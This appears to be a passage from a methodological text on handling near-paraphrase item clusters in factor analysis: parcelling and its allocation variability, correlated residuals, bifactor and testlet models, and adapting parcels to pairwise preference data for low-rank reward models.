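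Marsh, Lüdtke and colleagues took a stricter view the same year in *Why item parcels are (almost) never appropriate* (2013). They accept parcels mainly where a test on the separate items supports a single dimension for each factor. One such test compares a model in which each item can load on only one factor with one in which it can load on all of them. If the second model fits better, parcels are usually a bad idea because they would hide the difference in fit. The compassion survey would fail such a test because of its animal items.

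Sonya Sterba's objection applies even to items that pass. In theory, the assignment of items to parcels should make no difference to the correlation between two factors if each item measures just one of them. Let C be the covariance matrix of the items, and let A be a matrix that says which items to average. The covariance matrix of the parcels is

ACA′ = A(ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ + Δ)A′

where Λ holds the loadings, Φ the covariances of the factors, Ψ the unique variances and Δ the chance deviations in the sample. Changing A leaves Φ alone. But it also changes how the chance deviations combine, and these affect the estimates. There are many possible versions of A, too. Twelve items can fill three parcels of four in 34,650 ways.

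Sterba and MacCallum measured the effect in a simulation with two factors that truly correlated at 0.25. Every item measured only one factor. For each sample of people, they randomly assigned the items to parcels 100 times. In one sample of 75 people, with three parcels of three items per factor and loadings of 0.40, the estimated correlation ranged from 0.13 to 0.43 depending only on the assignment. In a sample of 100 people, 64% of the assignments gave a statistically significant correlation. With loadings of 0.70 and 250 people, the estimates hardly varied.

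Analysts who use parcels need not assign items at random. If theory says a trait has several facets, they can put one item from each facet in every parcel. This avoids part of the problem, because it prevents accidents such as two paraphrases landing together, but Sterba (2019), in *Problems with Rationales for Parceling that Fail to Consider Parcel-Allocation Variability*, points out that such a plan seldom settles which item goes where. A well-known extraversion questionnaire has 36 items in six facets, and there are 193 trillion ways to build six parcels with one item from each facet. Sterba tried 1,000 of them on data from 102 people, and several standard measures of fit ranged from good to poor. The small sample makes the variation larger, but psychologists often recommend parcels for small samples.

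Sterba and Rights (2016), in *Accounting for Parcel-Allocation Variability in Practice*, suggest repeating the analysis with M random assignments and averaging the estimates. The variance of the averaged estimate is

V = W + B + B/M

where W is the average squared standard error, which reflects the choice of people, and B is the variance of the estimates between assignments. If the typical standard error is 0.13 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.06 across 100 assignments, the combined standard error is 0.14. This gives one answer where there were many. In an earlier example, the effect of agreeableness on practical support from others had been significant in 78% of assignments and not in the other 22%, which left readers to decide for themselves what to believe.

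Averaging over assignments does not remove the effect of repeated items, though. Over all random assignments of the eighteen items to six parcels, the attitude to animals still accounts for about 12% of the average covariance between parcels, so the analyst would get a stable estimate that is biased towards that attitude.

Much of this dispute does not apply to near-paraphrases. If the analyst puts each known cluster into one parcel and leaves every other item separate, only one assignment of items to parcels is possible. The result then depends on whether the analyst has identified the clusters correctly.

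### Why parcelling can be circular

An exploratory analysis is meant to find out how many dimensions there are, but an analyst needs some idea of them to decide which items to combine. *The Impact of Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Parceling Strategies on Hierarchical Multidimensional Models* warns that different parceling strategies can produce qualitatively different factors, and says the analyst should choose one in advance, based on theory. Someone looking for unknown value axes has no such theory. Accordingly, Sterba and Rights (2017) note that methodologists discourage using parcels when developing new scales.

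Combining items into parcels can hide a real second value. Suppose the fourteen distinct items in the compassion survey measured two values, with seven items on kindness to people one meets and seven on public policy. Items on the same value correlate at 0.45 and items on different values at 0.15. The two largest eigenvalues are 4.75 and 2.65, and any of the usual rules would keep both dimensions. An analyst who already believes in one broad compassion might make seven "balanced" parcels, each with one item on kindness and one on policy. The parcels correlate with one another at 0.52, the second eigenvalue falls to 0.48, and one factor fits perfectly, so the analysis appears to confirm the analyst's belief.

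Analysts can reduce this risk by forming parcels only from clusters they identified before looking at the axes. The remaining items stay separate, so they can still form any axis that their correlations support.

Combining items is still somewhat circular because it hides any difference between them, as with the two similarly worded statements about assisted dying. One safeguard is to split a doubtful parcel in two and refit the model. If the halves have clearly different correlations with the rest of the items, the parcel was a mistake.

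### Correlated residuals

The alternative to combining the items is to fit a model that expects paraphrases to agree. The smallest change is to let their residuals correlate. In the ordinary one-factor model,

xᵢ = λᵢg + εᵢ

the residuals ε of different items are unrelated. For two items in the same cluster, the analyst instead estimates their covariance,

cov(εᵢ, εⱼ) = θᵢⱼ

and keeps it at zero for all other pairs. Little and colleagues consider this legitimate where two items share wording. In the compassion survey, every pair of animal items would have a residual covariance of 0.40, and the loadings on compassion would return to their correct value of 0.55 for all twenty items.

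Allowing residuals to correlate works well for one or two stray pairs, but each pair needs its own estimate, so six paraphrases need 15 estimates and a family of forty prompts needs 780. A long list of correlated residuals also has no natural interpretation. The analyst learns that the 15 pairs of animal items agree more than expected, but does not get a score for each person's attitude to animals.

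Choosing the pairs by how much they improve the fit is risky. Software lists the residual correlations that would help most, and many analysts add them from the top until the model fits. The twenty items form 190 pairs, so even if a one-factor model were exactly right, testing each pair at the 5% level would flag about nine or ten by chance. Analysts can avoid most of these false positives by adding correlations only between items with nearly the same wording, or by checking that the additions also improve the fit in data from other people.

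### A factor for each cluster

With larger clusters, it is more economical to give each one a factor of its own:

xᵢ = λᵢg + γᵢs_c + eᵢ

Here s_c is a person's position on whatever cluster c has in common beyond the broad trait, and γᵢ is the item's loading on it. Items outside the cluster have a γ of zero, and s_c is uncorrelated with g and with the factors of other clusters. Two items in the cluster then have a covariance of

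λᵢλⱼ + γᵢγⱼ

Adding a factor for the six animal items takes six new loadings instead of 15 covariances. In the example, each item loads at 0.55 on compassion and 0.63 on the animal factor, which reproduces the correlation of 0.70 between the items.

This is a bifactor model, meaning that it has one general factor for all the items and specific factors for subsets of them. Bifactor models usually assign every item to a specific factor, but here the distinct items need none. Testlet models are a stricter version. A testlet was originally a set of exam questions about the same passage or diagram, and the model assumes that the shared effect is proportional to the general loading:

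xᵢ = λᵢ(g + t_c) + eᵢ

The analyst then estimates only one new number per cluster, the variance of t_c, which in the compassion survey would be 0.40/0.30 = 1.33. For close paraphrases the assumption is reasonable, because any two of them should reflect the broad value and the narrow subject in much the same proportion. (Some writers also use "testlet" as another word for a parcel.)

A cluster factor is mathematically the same as the bloated specific factor, but the analyst specifies in advance that it belongs to one group of items, so it is no longer counted as a broad value alongside compassion. The analyst can then look for further broad factors in what remains. Each person also gets separate scores for compassion and for attitude to animals, which deletion and parcelling do not provide.

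Even with this model, the analyst needs new items to determine whether the cluster factor is a real attitude or a reaction to the wording. Separating the general factor from the cluster factor also requires enough items outside the cluster. If a survey contained only the six paraphrases, the model would fit equally well however their correlation of 0.70 was divided between the compassion factor and the animal factor.

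### Sample size and overfitting

These models need more people when the shared part is weaker. With n people, the margin of error of a small residual correlation is roughly ±2/√n. A hundred people would be enough to detect the residual correlation of 0.57 between two animal items, but a loosely related family with a residual correlation of 0.05 would need about 1,600 for a single pair. Setting all the loadings within a cluster equal, or using the testlet version, reduces the number needed by pooling evidence from many pairs. A cluster of only two items requires one of these constraints, because one correlation cannot determine two loadings. In small samples, the software may fail to find a solution or may report an impossible negative error variance.

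Flexible models also fit well too easily. Bonifay, Cai and colleagues call a model's general tendency to fit data its fitting propensity. In their example, research on mental disorders, hundreds of studies have proposed a single general factor behind all kinds of symptoms, mostly because a bifactor model fits well. If that model would also fit many datasets without such a factor, a good fit is weak evidence for the factor. An analyst who models ten prompt families with ten cluster factors should expect a better fit than with one factor, and should compare the models on data from new people.

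A general factor can also come from differences between groups of people. Strauss and Preacher show that a bifactor solution can be an artefact when the data contain groups that the analyst ignores. In an international dataset like PRISM, if people in some countries tend to agree more with every item, this can inflate the loadings on the general factor. Before accepting a general factor as a broad value, the analyst can fit a multilevel model, which separates differences between groups from differences within them.

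Parcelling is a poor way to simplify a model that already has cluster factors. Choi and colleagues (2026) tried eight parcelling strategies in bifactor models that predict an outcome, and found that keeping the items separate tended to work better. The strategies varied considerably in performance, and the best often came close to the item-level model. An analyst should therefore use either a parcel or a cluster factor for each cluster, and choose the cluster factor if the cluster's narrow subject matters for prediction.

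### Parcels for pairwise choices

Preference data need some preparation before an analyst can average them. The simulations by Sterba and MacCallum and by Cao and Liang used continuous answers, so they offer little guidance on how well parcels work for choices. The steps below apply the same logic to choices.

First, the analyst aligns the responses. For a family of prompts about abortion, the analyst might assign +1 for choosing the response that stressed a woman's right to decide and −1 for choosing the one that stressed protecting the unborn. The parcel should exclude comparisons whose responses do not differ in this way. For example, if one response answers and the other declines, the choice measures a dislike of refusals.

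The prompts in a family may also differ in how people usually respond. Suppose 90% of people choose the autonomy response when the woman's life is in danger, and 50% do so when the reason is financial. The average codes are 0.8 and 0. Someone who saw only the first prompt and chose as most people did would look like a firm supporter of autonomy. Subtracting each prompt's average corrects this, so an autonomy choice counts as +0.2 on the first prompt and +1 on the second.

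Next, the analyst averages each person's choices within the family. The average needs to carry the number of answers with it. Suppose one person judged a single evenly split prompt and chose autonomy, which gives an average of 1.0. Another judged ten such prompts and chose autonomy on nine, which gives 0.8. The second person has provided much better evidence of a leaning towards autonomy, despite the lower average. If two choices by the same person within the family correlate at ρ, the error variance of an average of n choices is about

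(1 − ρ)/n

With a ρ of 0.40, that is 0.60 for the first person and 0.06 for the second. The factor model for person i and family f becomes

ȳ = λ_f gᵢ + s_if + e_if, with var(e_if) = (1 − ρ_f)/n_if

and the analyst supplies the error variances instead of treating everybody's average as equally precise. For a quick estimate of a person's leaning, the analyst can multiply the average by nρ/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). This shrinks the first person's score to 0.40 and the second's to 0.70, which puts them in a more sensible order.

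Many people will have judged no prompts from a given family. Their parcel for that family should be blank, since a zero would mean that they were evenly divided. The analyst can fit the model by maximum likelihood to the parcels each person has, or fill in the blanks many times with plausible values and combine the results. Both methods assume that, given the answers a person did provide, whether a parcel is missing is unrelated to what the person would have chosen. That is reasonable if the developer assigned prompts at random. If people wrote their own prompts, those who never mentioned abortion may well feel differently about it from those who did, and the analyst could find this out only by asking some of them.

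Parcels also help with sparse data. In the earlier case of 1,500 people who each judge ten of 1,000 prompts, few pairs of prompts have any respondents in common. If the prompts fall into 25 families of 40, about 160 people judge at least one prompt from each of any two families. The analyst can then estimate correlations between families, though not between individual prompts. These estimates will be noisy because most of these people will have answered only one prompt per family.

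The analyst can similarly average the difference vectors from one person's choices within a family, so that each person contributes one vector per family to the principal component analysis. This stops one user from dominating the axes with hundreds of versions of a question. However, a family that thousands of people judged still contributes thousands of vectors, so the analyst would have to cap or weight it as before.

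For a low-rank reward model such as LoRe, an analyst could add the counterpart of a cluster factor. If c is +1 when response a takes the autonomy side and −1 when response b does, the probability that person i prefers a to b is

σ(wᵢ · [R(x, a) − R(x, b)] + u_if · c)

where σ is the logistic function and u_if is the person's own leaning on that family. The shared reward functions R then have less reason to represent the abortion template, because u can account for choices that are peculiar to it. Training needs a penalty that keeps u close to zero unless the person's choices clearly support a larger value. If the penalty is too weak, u will also absorb any broad concern with autonomy that shows up in the abortion prompts. The analyst can choose its strength by testing how well the shared functions predict choices in families that were not part of the training data.

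### Choosing a remedy

In the compassion survey, four ways of handling the six animal items all leave a single broad axis: keeping only one item, down-weighting all six, putting them in an isolated parcel, or giving them a cluster factor. The choice of method therefore hardly affects the main result. It matters more when families are loosely related, when few people answered more than one item, or when the narrow subject is itself of interest.

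| Remedy | Best suited to | What it requires | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or a cap | Very close paraphrases on a subject of no special interest | A rule for choosing what to keep, set in advance | Loses precision, evidence of consistency and answers from small groups |
| Weights | Long lists of comparisons, or large and loosely related families | An estimate of how much the items overlap | Over-corrects if the items are less alike than assumed |
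| One isolated parcel per cluster | Clusters in which many people answered several items | Clusters identified beforehand, with choices coded in the same direction | Hides any real difference between the combined items |
| Correlated residuals | One or two stray pairs in a questionnaire | Enough people who answered both items | Fits chance correlations if the analyst picks pairs by their effect on fit |
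| A factor for each cluster | Studies of both the broad value and the narrow subject | Several items inside and outside the cluster, and a fairly large sample | Overfits, or absorbs part of a broad value |
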